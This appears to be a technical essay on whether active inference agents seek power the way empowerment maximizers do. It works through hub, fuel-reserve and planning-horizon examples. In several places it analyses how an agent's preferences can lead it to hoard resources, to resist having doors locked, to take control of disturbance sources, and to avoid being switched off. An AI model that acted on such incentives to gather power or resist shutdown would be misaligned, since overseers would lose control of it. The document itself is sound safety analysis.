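# Do active inference agents seek power as empowerment maximizers do?

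## What power, empowerment and expected free energy mean

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and updates its beliefs as it makes observations. It then picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that depends on how well the plan's predicted outcomes match the agent's preferences and how much the agent expects to learn. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the theory to model behaviour, and engineers have used it to build robots and other artificial agents.

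Empowerment comes from research on adaptive systems. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general measure of an agent's control, defined as how much the agent could influence what it will later perceive. An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks power by construction, in the sense that it looks for places from which it can reliably bring about many different outcomes, whether or not it has any use for them.

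Whether active inference agents also come to gather options and resources matters for AI safety. One reason Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give for measuring power, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, is that optimal agents tend to acquire it across a wide range of objectives. It would be useful to know whether active inference agents are an exception.

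Empowerment and expected free energy both involve mutual information, but empowerment scores a state by what the agent could do there, whereas expected free energy scores a plan by what it will probably bring about. For example, a corridor lined with unlocked doors has high empowerment even if the agent never opens one, but a plan to go down the corridor is scored only on what the agent would see and learn along the way and at the end.

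### Empowerment

In a companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, start from familiar cases of power. Money lets a person engage in more activities, and high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. In the board game Othello a player with more available moves is, other things equal, better off. What these have in common is that the agent could do many different things if it wanted to. The authors turn this into a quantity:

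E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

Here s is the state in which the agent stands, A is the action it might take (or a sequence of n actions), O is the observation it would make afterwards, and p(a) is a probability distribution over actions. I(A; O) is the mutual information between action and observation. It is the number of bits that the observation reveals, on average, about which action came before it, and it splits into two entropies:

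I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

H(O) measures how varied the observations are. H(O|A) measures how uncertain they remain given the action. The difference is large only when many observations are possible and the action determines which one occurs.

The maximum in front comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender picks a signal and a receiver reads it at the other end of a noisy channel. The channel's capacity is the most information the sender could get across by using the signals in the best proportions. For empowerment, the agent's actuators are the sender, its sensors are the receiver, and the world between them is the channel.

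If an agent has two buttons, and one reliably turns a lamp red while the other reliably turns it green, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the colour changes at random regardless of the buttons, empowerment is 0, even though the colour varies as much as before. A hundred buttons that all produce the same colour also give 0 bits.

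Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show that in a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues worked this out for an agent that can stay put or step to any of four neighbouring cells on an open grid. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits for five.

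Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. An immovable box blocks some paths, so five-step empowerment near it drops to as low as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment nearby to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. Empowerment only counts control that the agent can perceive, so when they removed the box's position from the agent's sensor, the pushable box added nothing and empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere.

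An empowerment maximizer uses these numbers to compare the states within its reach and moves towards the one with the highest value. It can also improve its sensors and actuators, and Klyubin and colleagues study this second route in their experiments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum a device for scoring the state. It does not describe how the agent behaves. Salge and colleagues likewise stress that empowerment concerns only how the agent could affect the world. For example, an agent in the corridor of unlocked doors would exercise its control to the full by choosing a door at random, but an empowerment maximizer does not do so if the rooms behind the doors offer fewer options than the corridor.

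An empowerment maximizer also has a reason to avoid death and confinement. After it is destroyed, its choice of action makes no difference, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues describe this as a natural drive for death aversion, and it arises even if the objective doesn't mention survival.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish several kinds of empowerment. *Objective* empowerment is calculated from how the environment really responds to the agent's actions, and *subjective* empowerment from the agent's beliefs about that response. *Potential* empowerment lets the agent choose freely among its actions, as the definition assumes, while *actual* empowerment includes only the choices its preferences leave open. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where the ball goes next, but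 in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves one option, so actual empowerment is smaller. Unless stated otherwise, empowerment here means potential empowerment. In the example below, the agent's beliefs are correct, so objective and subjective empowerment are equal.

Besides influence of this sort, power can mean how well an agent could attain the various goals it might have. POWER, the measure used in the best-known power-seeking theorems, captures this second sense by averaging attainable value over many reward functions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a robot helping a human, and prove that if the human could attain many distinct goals, the human's empowerment must be at least a certain amount. But high empowerment does not guarantee that the human can attain many goals. A control panel with a thousand working switches gives its user high empowerment even if no switch does anything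 the user wants, and an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment can prefer it to a plain panel that lets the user attain every goal they might have. In simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment and goal attainment were somewhat correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Showing that an agent increases its empowerment therefore does not show that it has become better able to attain its goals.

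### One cycle of an active inference agent

In the discrete version of active inference, time advances in steps and the world is always in one of a finite number of states. These states are called hidden because the agent usually cannot see them directly. The agent's model has a likelihood, P(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation o in each state s, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. The designer also adds a *preference prior* C, a probability distribution over outcomes that gives preferred outcomes high probability.

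Each cycle begins when the agent receives an observation and revises Q(s), its distribution over hidden states. Exact Bayesian revision often takes too much computation, so the agent looks for the distribution closest to the exact result within some manageable family, by minimizing variational free energy. This quantity is an upper bound on surprisal, the negative log probability of the observations the agent already has. The agent scores plans with a different quantity, expected free energy, which concerns future observations and, as *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) points out, is not a bound of that sort.

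Next the agent lists candidate policies. In active inference a policy, written π, is a sequence of actions, such as "right, then wait". In reinforcement learning it is a rule that assigns an action to each state. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) contrasts this rule with active inference, where an agent may take different actions in the same state at different times, depending on what it believes about the hidden states. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Four actions over five steps give 1,024 policies, so larger implementations search them selectively.

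For each policy π, the agent uses its model to predict the states the policy would lead to, Q(s|π), and from these the observations the agent would receive, Q(o|π). It then computes the policy's expected free energy, G(π), summed over the steps it looks ahead.

Finally it turns scores into a choice. In the form that *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (2020) uses, the probability of a policy is

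P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′))

where the sum runs over all candidate policies π′. The number γ is the policy precision. With γ = 1, a policy whose G is lower by one unit is about 2.7 times as likely as its rival; with γ = 4 it is about 55 times as likely. The spread of this distribution is the policy entropy. The agent samples an action accordingly, carries it out, receives a new observation and starts again.

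Implementations add to this core. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes a version in which a policy's probability also depends on how well it accounts for past observations. *Generalised free energy and active inference* includes a fixed prior over policies, which can represent habit. These additions can change what an agent does without changing how G scores policies.

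### Expected free energy

The most readable form of G for a single future step has a term for preferences and a term for information:

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

Both expectations E are taken over the observations that the agent predicts under the policy. C(o) is the probability that the preference prior gives to observation o, so ln C(o) is higher for preferred outcomes and plays the role of reward or utility in other theories. The minus sign makes G low when the agent predicts preferred outcomes. If an outcome had C(o) = 0, −ln C(o) would be infinite, and no finite benefit could offset any chance of that outcome.

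The second term is the *epistemic value*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ R) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/R(x)], which measures how far the distribution P departs from R and is zero only when they are identical. Here it compares what the agent would believe about the hidden state after the observation, Q(s|o,π), with what it predicts beforehand, Q(s|π). If observations under a policy would change the agent's beliefs a lot, the policy has high epistemic value, which lowers its G.

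The same quantity has a second decomposition:

G(π) = KL(Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)) + E[H(P(o|s))]

The first term is the *risk*, the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preference prior. The second is the *ambiguity*, the uncertainty of observations given the hidden states, averaged over the states the policy leads to. A foggy street at night has high ambiguity because even a walker who knew where they stood could not predict what they would see.

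The second form can be derived from the first. Epistemic value is the mutual information between hidden states and observations, so it equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the first form gives −E[ln C(o)] − H(Q(o|π)) + ambiguity, where the first two terms sum to the risk. The substitution requires Q(s|o,π) to be the exact posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the likelihood and the predicted states. An agent that uses an approximate posterior will get a different number from each form. Kiefer's derivation has an approximation sign at the corresponding step.

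Three small plans show how the terms trade off. The agent can see red or green, and C gives each colour probability 1/2. The figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | −E[ln C(o)] | Epistemic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is certainly red and the agent sees it clearly | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A coin toss sets the lamp and the agent sees it clearly | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
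| The lamp is certainly red but the sensor reports colours at random | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

All three plans score equally on the preference term. The coin toss wins because the agent predicts a spread of outcomes that matches C or, in the terms of the first form, because it will learn something. An ordinary reward maximizer with equal rewards for red and green would be indifferent between the plans. Minimizing G is therefore equivalent to maximizing expected utility only where outcomes are certain or the extra terms cancel.

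Researchers disagree about how well C represents what the agent "wants". Wilson and colleagues treat it as a formal counterpart of desire, distinct from belief. In Kiefer's account, preferences describe the range of conditions that a self-maintaining system must stay within to persist. He says that a preference distribution specified by the designer separately from the predictive model is common in simulations but "not a deep feature" of the theory. He adds that in practice C works much like a hand-written reward function. This practical point matters most for the question of power-seeking, because the agent's behaviour depends on the C that somebody chooses.

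### The dispute over formulations

Papers on active inference do not all define G the same way. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) collected four formulations and asked whether a single definition could yield them all. Two are the forms above, one combining preferences with information gain and the other combining risk over observations with ambiguity. The third keeps the ambiguity term but measures risk over hidden *states*, as the divergence of Q(s|π) from a distribution of preferred states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a widely used synthesis of the theory, scores policies this way. The fourth combines the entropy of the predicted states with an "expected energy" that contains the preferences.

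The four formulations of expected free energy fall into two pairs. In the observation-based pair, risk over observations plus ambiguity equals the form with preferences and information gain. In the state-based pair, risk over states plus ambiguity equals the form with entropy and expected energy. The state-based value is never lower than the observation-based value and is generally higher. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) calls a counterpart of this gap the expected evidence bound, a divergence that cannot be negative. Two agents with the same model could therefore rank the same plans differently because their designers chose different formulas.

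The proofs also assume that applying the likelihood to the preferences over states gives the preferences over observations. This assumption is stronger than it looks. The revised version of Champion and colleagues' paper gives an example with two states and a sensor that identifies the state correctly 60 per cent of the time. If a designer wants the agent to prefer the first observation with probability 0.8, the matching preferences over states would have to be 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. No mixture of states could make this sensor report the first observation more than 60 per cent of the time.

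Both definitions have drawbacks. Risk over states can be derived from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states, but it recovers only two of the four formulations. Risk over observations recovers all four if one accepts upper bounds, but Champion and colleagues judge that it still rests on its intuitive appeal. Friston and colleagues have proposed a different foundation in physics, under which the formulations coincide in systems with almost no random fluctuation. Champion and colleagues accept this result but object that it leaves out noisy systems, which the ambiguity term is meant to handle. They do not claim that working agents are incoherent, since an implementation can plan well with preferences over observations alone or over states alone. However, one kind of implementation cannot be translated directly into the other.

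One remark in their paper touches on power. To explain the entropy term in the fourth formulation, they say that a good policy "keeps our options open" by allowing the agent to reach a wide variety of states. This description is loose, because the term measures the spread of states to which a single, fixed sequence of actions might lead. That spread can be large for an agent that has no options, such as one blown about by the wind, and it can be zero under every plan of an agent with twenty reliable plans to choose from. Empowerment subtracts this kind of uncontrolled variety.

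From here on, G means risk over observations plus ambiguity, or equally, with an exact posterior, the form with preferences and epistemic value.

### The hub example

A building with six places is enough to compare the objectives. From the start, the agent can go left or right. Left leads to a closed room, where the agent can only stay. Right leads to a hub, where it can wait or enter room 1, room 2 or room 3, which are also closed. The closed rooms are *absorbing states*, which the agent can never leave once it enters. Each action has only one possible result, and the agent always sees where it is. It plans two steps ahead and has preferences only about where it ends up.

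| Place | Available actions | Empowerment over one step | Empowerment over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left, right | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| Hub | wait, enter 1, enter 2, enter 3 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Any closed room | stay | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

An empowerment maximizer at the start compares 0 bits on the left with 2 bits on the right, so it goes right. In the hub, waiting keeps the 2 bits and entering any room loses them, so it waits indefinitely. Over two steps, the start has a slightly higher value than the hub because five places are within reach, but no action would keep the agent there, so its choice is the same. The agent will not enter a room, whatever is inside. Salge and colleagues name this as a clear reason not to use the method for some tasks, since an empowerment-maximizing algorithm will not seek out a goal state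 that is not highly empowered.

For the active inference agent there are five policies: left then stay, right then wait, and right followed by entering room 1, 2 or 3. Each ends in a different place with certainty. Ambiguity is zero because the agent sees where it is, and epistemic value is zero because it has nothing to find out. What remains is

G(π) = −ln C(final place)

The dispute over definitions doesn't affect this example, because states and observations are the same thing in this building. Both decompositions and all four formulations that Champion and colleagues discuss give this result.

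Suppose C gives room 2 probability 0.6 and each of the other four possible endings 0.1. Then G is 0.51 for the policy that ends in room 2 and 2.30 for every other policy, including the one that waits in the hub. The number of doors in the hub does not enter the calculation. If C instead gives 0.6 to the closed room on the left, going left has the lowest G, so the active inference agent favours the plan that the empowerment maximizer rules out.

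### Seeking power and merely gaining it

An agent may go to the hub, where it has options, for different reasons. *Intrinsic power-seeking* means seeking control or options because the objective itself rewards them. The empowerment maximizer does this when it goes to the hub for the 2 bits of empowerment. *Instrumental power-seeking* means seeking control, options or resources because they help to reach something else. The agent that prefers room 2 goes to the hub because the way to room 2 runs through it. Power can also come as a side effect. Suppose the hub is the only warm place in the building and an agent prefers warmth. It will go right and wait there, with 2 bits of empowerment that it neither sought nor needs.

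All of these agents go right on the first move, so it can't be used to distinguish them. On the second move, the agent bound for room 2 opens the door and its empowerment drops from 2 bits to 0, while the empowerment maximizer and the agent that likes warmth both stay in the hub. Locking the inner doors before the agents set out would distinguish these two. The hub's empowerment would fall to 0 bits, so the empowerment maximizer would have no more reason to go right than left, while the agent that likes warmth would still go right.

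Adding options also affects the two kinds of agent differently. Ten more rooms off the hub would raise the hub's empowerment to log₂ 14 ≈ 3.81 bits. That is a gain for an empowerment maximizer, but it doesn't bring an agent heading for room 2 any closer to it. Instrumental power-seeking can still be extensive, because some goals need a great deal of control or very large resources, but its extent depends on the goal and the obstacles in the way.

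The same distinctions predict how each agent would respond if someone came to lock the doors and the agent could prevent it. The empowerment maximizer always has a reason to keep every door unlocked. The agent on its way to room 2 has a reason to protect only the door it needs, and only until it has gone through. The agent that came to the hub for the warmth has no reason to resist, even though it has as much power there as the empowerment maximizer.

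## How preferences over outcomes lead an agent to acquire resources, and when they stop

An active inference agent can have an instrumental reason to gather fuel or tools even if its preference prior C doesn't include them. It has one when the resource brings a policy's predicted outcomes closer to C within the steps the agent plans over, because this lowers the risk term and so lowers G.

In the hub example, the agent that prefers room 2 has C = 0.6 for that room and 0.1 for each of the other four endings. If the door to room 2 sticks half the time and leaves the agent in the hub, the plan to enter room 2 has a risk of 0.71 nats. If the agent can pick up a crowbar on the way that opens the door nine times in ten, the risk falls to 0.36 nats. Because C covers only places, the agent would have no reason to pick up the crowbar if the door worked properly.

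A safe position can lower risk in the same way, by making outcomes that are improbable under C less likely to occur. How much an agent will give up for safety depends on the shape of C. An outcome with C = 0.01 carries a penalty of 4.6 nats, and one with C = 0.0001 carries a penalty of 9.2, so an agent whose prior falls steeply for bad outcomes will be very cautious.

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that minimizing risk makes an agent averse to gambles even when they leave the expected payoff unchanged. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which one top arm pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom reveals which is which. With two moves, an agent can read the cue and then collect a certain $1,000, or try an arm immediately and end with either $2,000 or nothing. They describe the active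 inference agent as reading the cue first, whereas a reward maximizer is indifferent between the two options.

The risk term doesn't produce this difference under the paper's preferences. The log preference is 1,000 for the reward, −1,000 for the loss and 0 elsewhere, so on the first move it averages 0 for both the cue and an untested arm. The agent's uncertainty about the maze is also the same in both cases. To favour the cue, the agent would need a prior that counts the loss slightly more than the gain. According to the paper, a reward maximizer behaves like the active inference agent once the loss is scored at −1,001. Caution therefore depends on the preferences (C) that the designer chooses.

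### Staying alive

Much of the active inference literature is about organisms, and there the basic preference is to stay alive. *Consciousness in active inference* treats the quantities that must stay within bounds, such as core body temperature and blood pH, as "prior preferences" of high precision, so C puts nearly all its probability on a narrow range of values. Death produces observations that are very improbable under C, such as a body temperature of 10 °C, so it needs no special rule.

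Death is also an absorbing state, so G sums its penalty over every remaining step. If C gives the observations that follow death a probability of 0.001, each step spent dead adds 6.9 nats to G. Dying with ten steps left in the planning horizon therefore adds 69 nats, which is more than most preferences about a task could offset.

An empowerment maximizer always has a reason to avoid death. An active inference agent has one only if C makes the observations that follow death improbable, or if it must be alive to bring about something it prefers. A designer could remove the first reason by giving "switched off" a high probability in C. An agent whose C concerns a single delivery would still have a reason to stay alive, but only until it had made the delivery.

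*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that needs food, water and oxygen, and dies if its level of any of them crosses a lethal limit. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with one food tile and one water tile. Drinking puts it under water, where its oxygen falls. It chooses among three-step plans by minimizing risk plus ambiguity.

With fixed preferences and equally reliable signals about all its needs, the agent survived for 56 per cent of a 120-step episode on average. When its preference for food or water grew with its estimate of how hungry or thirsty it was, survival rose to 67 per cent, but with only eleven layouts the interval around this gain included zero. Giving the agent more reliable information about its most urgent need raised survival to 83 per cent alone and to 94 per cent when combined with the changing preferences.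 In a further experiment on 72 new layouts, the changing preferences increased survival by about 8 percentage points on average, though not on the layouts the researchers had classed as difficult.

On the original layouts, stronger preferences also kept the agent's most endangered need further from the lethal limit, by an average of 5 per cent of that need's range. One would expect this self-protective behaviour from the risk term, but it isn't evidence of hoarding, because the tiles never run out and the agent can't carry anything away. The agent's preferences also refer directly to food and water, so it doesn't have to work out that they are useful. Because Grimbly and colleagues tied those preferences to hunger and thirst, each one weakens as the agent meets the corresponding need.

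### Defending a set point

A preference for a narrow range gives an agent a reason to resist whatever pushes it out. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* shows this in a simple simulation of a fictitious physiological state with a set point of 1. When the environment shifts the state by 1.5 units, the controller responds with an action proportional to the error, weighted by the precision of the set point. The state returns to 1 and the corrective action dies away. Later the controller predicts further disturbances and raises the set point to 2 before they arrive.

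This controller reacts to errors and doesn't compare policies by their expected free energy. An agent that plans with G and has a similar preference would also act both to correct disturbances and to prepare for them. It would stop correcting a disturbance once it had dealt with it, but preparing could lead it to build up a buffer while nothing is wrong. Physiologists call such anticipatory regulation allostasis, and *Resilience phenotypes derived from an active inference account of allostasis* argues that it requires a predictive model of one's own agency in relation to the environment.

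An agent with a model like that may hold its set point most easily by removing the source of the disturbance. If somebody keeps opening a window, an agent that prefers 20 °C can turn up the heating each time or lock the window. Preferring a fixed temperature therefore doesn't limit how much control the agent will take to maintain it.

### How far ahead the agent plans

A resource affects G only if its benefits arrive within the planning horizon. Suppose C assigns a probability of 0.99 to being warm and 0.01 to being cold at every step. A step that is certain to be warm then adds 0.01 nats to G, and a step that is certain to be cold adds 4.61. The agent's house will stay warm for two more steps and then go cold. The agent can fetch fuel from a depot, which would mean spending one step in the cold and then staying warm from then on, but it can only go now because the depot is about to close.

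| Steps planned ahead | G if the agent stays in | G if it fetches fuel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.62 | stay |
| 3 | 4.63 | 4.63 | tie |
| 4 | 9.23 | 4.64 | fetch |

The preferences are the same in every row. The agent that plans two steps ahead ends up cold because the cold comes after its planning horizon. A longer horizon can also make an agent want more resources. If each unit of fuel heats the house for one step, an agent that plans for a thousand steps can use a thousand units, even though it never wants to be more than ordinarily warm.

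Simulations often use short planning horizons because longer ones take so much computation. Short horizons limit resource acquisition, but only as a side effect of constrained computing power, and better search methods would weaken that limit.

Designers can also make up for a short horizon by writing intermediate goals into C. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) call this goal shaping. They trained agents to cross a 3 × 3 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and gave some of them a separate preferred position for each step. Those with sharply defined intermediate goals all reached the far corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with only the final goal made more mistakes but learned more about the grid, and eventually found all six routes.

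Goal shaping changes an agent's motive for acquiring a resource from needing it to preferring it for its own sake. If a designer makes "holding fuel" the preferred outcome for step 3, the agent will seek fuel at step 3 whether or not it still needs any.

### Preferences that lead an agent to give up its options

The risk term can just as easily lead an agent to give up power. In the hub example, this happens when C assigns a probability of 0.6 to the closed room on the left. G is then 0.51 for going left and 2.30 for each alternative. The agent goes left 60 per cent of the time with a policy precision of γ = 1, and 99.7 per cent of the time with γ = 4.

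The move permanently reduces the agent's empowerment to 0, and no term in G penalises this. How often an active inference agent makes such a choice depends on how often C favours a dead end across the whole range of possible preferences.

### Matching a distribution and maximizing a score

When a resource does help, an active inference agent may stop collecting it sooner than a maximizer would. Suppose an agent cares only about being warm at the end of its plan, with C(warm) = 0.99 and C(cold) = 0.01. Its heating is unreliable, but it can set aside fuel reserves without penalty. Each reserve divides its chance of ending up cold by ten.

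| Reserves | Probability of being warm | Risk | Expected ln C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.144 | −0.470 |
| One | 0.99 | 0 | −0.056 |
| Two | 0.999 | 0.007 | −0.015 |

The agent always sees whether it is warm, so ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk. With one reserve, the predicted outcomes match C exactly, so the risk is zero. It can't go any lower, so the agent stops there. An agent that maximizes expected ln C, treating it as an ordinary utility, takes the second reserve. It would also take a third and a fourth if they were free, although each would add only a tenth as much as the one before.

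The two scores differ by the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which lowers the risk but has no effect on expected ln C. The second reserve improves expected ln C by 0.041 nats but lowers the entropy by 0.048, because it makes the future more predictable, so the risk rises slightly. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) calls maximizing expected ln C an evidence objective and matching predicted outcomes to C a divergence objective. According to that paper, most objectives in reinforcement learning derive from the evidence kind, so the point at which the agent stops adding reserves is a real difference between active inference and ordinary reward maximization.

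The agent's restraint is odd, though. It stops acquiring fuel because C assigns a probability of one in a hundred to being cold and a second reserve would make cold too rare, not because it has enough fuel and more would be a nuisance. Few people buying a heating system would consider 99.9 per cent reliability worse than 99 per cent.

The restraint is also weak. Perfect reliability would raise this agent's G by only 0.010 nats, compared with 0.144 for having no reserve. The agent would therefore take a second reserve if that reserve had any other use that lowered G by more than about a hundredth of a nat. To stop reliably at one reserve, the agent also has to be very sensitive to small differences in G. With a precision of γ = 1, it would choose one reserve and two reserves about 35 per cent of the time each, and no reserve 30 per cent of the time. Its precision would have to be nearly 700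 for one reserve to be a hundred times as likely as two.

An agent with sharper preferences acquires more reserves before it stops. If C(warm) is 0.999999, the risk is 1.056 with no reserve, 0.082 with one and 0.006 with two, and it reaches zero only at five. An engineer who wants a dependable machine could easily choose a prior like this, which removes most of the agent's restraint in acquiring reserves.

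An agent that doubts its resources are reliable will also collect more of them before stopping, even when C stays at 0.99. Suppose the agent thinks that each reserve has a one-in-ten chance of being spoiled. One reserve then gives a 0.981 probability of warmth and a risk of 0.0032, while two give 0.996 and a risk of 0.0027, so the agent takes two.

In some cases the agent never stops acquiring resources. Champion and colleagues showed that an imperfect sensor can make some preferences over observations impossible to satisfy. Suppose C gives "the thermometer reads warm" a probability of 0.99, but the thermometer is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Even a house that is always warm will produce a warm reading only 98 per cent of the time. Every extra reserve then brings the readings closer to C, but they never match it, so the agent behaves like a maximizer.

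### When active inference reproduces reward maximization

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent does exactly what a reward maximizer would do. They start from a reward function R and turn it into a preference prior:

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The sum runs over all states s′. The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. At β = 0 every state is equally preferred, and as β grows C concentrates on the states with the highest reward. Substituting this prior into the risk gives

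risk = −β E[R] − H(Q) + constant

The entropy H(Q) can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, but the reward term grows in proportion to β. As β goes to infinity, the plan with the lowest G is one that maximizes expected reward, and entropy matters only for choosing among plans with equal expected reward.

The result also requires the agent to know the transition probabilities and plan over a finite number of steps. If the states are hidden, the agent's inference about them must be exact. When inference is approximate, how closely the agent's choices follow the reward depends on how good the approximation is.

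An agent may need to adapt as events unfold, so reinforcement learning looks for a rule that gives an action for each state, rather than a fixed plan. Such a rule is called a policy in reinforcement learning, and it is Bellman optimal if no other policy earns more expected reward from any state at any time. Backward induction can find a Bellman optimal policy by working out the best last action in every possible state, then the best second-to-last action given what will follow, and so on back to the present.

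Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large β, the standard version of active inference is Bellman optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. Over longer horizons, the agent scores an action by adding up the weights of all the action sequences that begin with it, including sequences it would later abandon. In sophisticated inference, a recursive version of the theory, the agent scores each action assuming that its later actions will also minimize G in whatever state it reaches. In the same limit, this coincides with backward induction and is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon.

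In the fuel example, with a reward of 1 for warmth and 0 for cold, C(warm) = 0.99 corresponds to β ≈ 4.6, and C(warm) = 0.999999 to β ≈ 13.8. Each increase of about 2.3 in β makes the agent acquire one more reserve before stopping, and in the limit it never stops. An active inference agent's restraint therefore comes from having moderate preferences, and it loses that restraint when its preferences are extreme.

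Better planning makes this more of a concern. An agent limited to fixed sequences of actions can't plan to burn its fuel only if the heating fails. Sophisticated inference allows such conditional plans, so an agent that uses it can account for the value of a resource that is useful only in some circumstances. The most capable planner in this family therefore comes closest to an ideal reward maximizer when its preferences are extreme, and arguments about the instrumental motives of reward maximizers apply to it in the limit. It still wouldn't seek power in every case, since a reward maximizer would also go left in the hub example if the reward were there.

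Among plans with equal expected reward, the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy of future states. This entropy measures how unpredictable the future is, not how much control the agent has. The same is true of the entropy term that Champion and colleagues describe. Both papers describe entropy in terms of keeping options open, which could make the tie-breaker look like a preference for power.

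### Where preferences come from

Restraint depends heavily on C, which a designer sets in most artificial agents. Torresan and colleagues say that the preference distribution has to be specified in advance, because active inference agents in general can't learn what they ought to do, and that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify it. When researchers try active inference on standard reinforcement learning tasks, they often treat the reward signal as the agent's preferred observation.

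Many grid-world studies use what Torresan and colleagues call hard goals, which put almost all the probability on one state, like the 0.999999 prior in the fuel example. Soft goals spread the probability more widely. In their own experiment, hard goals worked best when combined with intermediate goals. Without intermediate goals, agents with soft goals did very slightly better, but there were only ten agents of each kind. The experiment gives designers one reason to use hard goals but doesn't show that agents need them to perform well.

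Agents can also learn about their preferences, in two senses. Da Costa and colleagues describe the first, in which agents learn which states produce reward. This changes an agent's beliefs about the world but not how much it wants reward, so its motives to acquire resources stay the same.

Other agents learn their preferences. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) studies an agent whose early interactions with its environment supply the distribution it later tries to preserve, so in effect it comes to prefer what it is used to. An agent used to heating that worked 99 per cent of the time would have no reason to aim for more. But an agent trained in a laboratory where the heating never failed would learn a C(warm) close to 1. If it were then moved to a less reliable building, it would gather reserves until conditions were as good as those it was trained in.

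In organisms, evolution has shaped many of the preferences. Body temperature can be too high as well as too low, so C encodes a preference for a range rather than for ever higher values. *Consciousness in active inference* adds that these ranges can shift with circumstances. For example, an animal's heart rate can rise while it flees a predator, which helps keep other variables within bounds over a longer period. Preferences like these give an agent a point at which to stop eating or warming itself, but not one at which to stop storing food or fuel, because having a full store doesn't raise its body temperature.

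Some engineered agents have homeostatic preferences. Grimbly and colleagues built a foraging agent of this kind, and *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) tests another with an artificial physiology. Both are attempts to model how living things regulate themselves. An engineer building a delivery robot has little reason to copy them, and would more naturally put most of the probability in C on "parcel delivered". The robot then has no reason to acquire anything more once it delivers as reliably as C specifies, but if that probability is set at 0.999999 and the roads are bad, it has a reason to seek spare batteries, a second route and priority at every junction.

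## Whether uncertainty over plans makes an agent keep its options open

An active inference agent spreads probability over all its policies, so an action that begins many good policies gets probability from each of them. The agent can therefore appear to prefer keeping its options open even when nothing in C rewards having options.

### Why the agent spreads its probability

The rule that makes a policy's probability proportional to exp(−γG) solves a minimization problem. Kiefer describes the quantity to be minimized, the *generalized free energy*, as the average of G over the agent's policies minus the policy entropy. With the precision γ written in, it is

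F = Σ Q(π) G(π) − (1/γ) H(Q)

where Q(π) is the probability of policy π and H(Q) is the policy entropy. The first term alone would put all the probability on the best policy. The entropy term pulls the other way, towards equal probabilities, and it pulls harder when γ is small.

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the minimum the derivative of F with respect to each Q(π) has to equal the same constant:

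G(π) + (1/γ)(ln Q(π) + 1) = constant

F is lowest when Q(π) ∝ exp(−γG(π)). Its minimum value is −(1/γ) ln Σ exp(−γG(π)), which is a single score for the whole set of policies.

Kiefer includes the entropy because the agent infers its own policy, just as it infers the hidden states. Variational inference keeps beliefs about both as spread out as the other terms allow.

To choose its next action a, the agent adds up the probabilities of the policies that begin with it:

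P(a) = Σ Q(π), summed over the policies that begin with a

If n policies begin with action a and all have the same G, they have the same combined weight as one policy with a score of G − (ln n)/γ. The action therefore gets a bonus of (ln n)/γ nats because the agent could continue in n ways.

### The bonus in the hub example

In the hub example, one policy begins with going left (then staying) and four begin with going right (then waiting, or entering room 1, 2 or 3). If C gives all five endings a probability of 0.2, every policy has a G of 1.61 nats and a probability of 1/5. The agent therefore goes right four times in five, although C gives the closed room on the left the same probability as every other ending.

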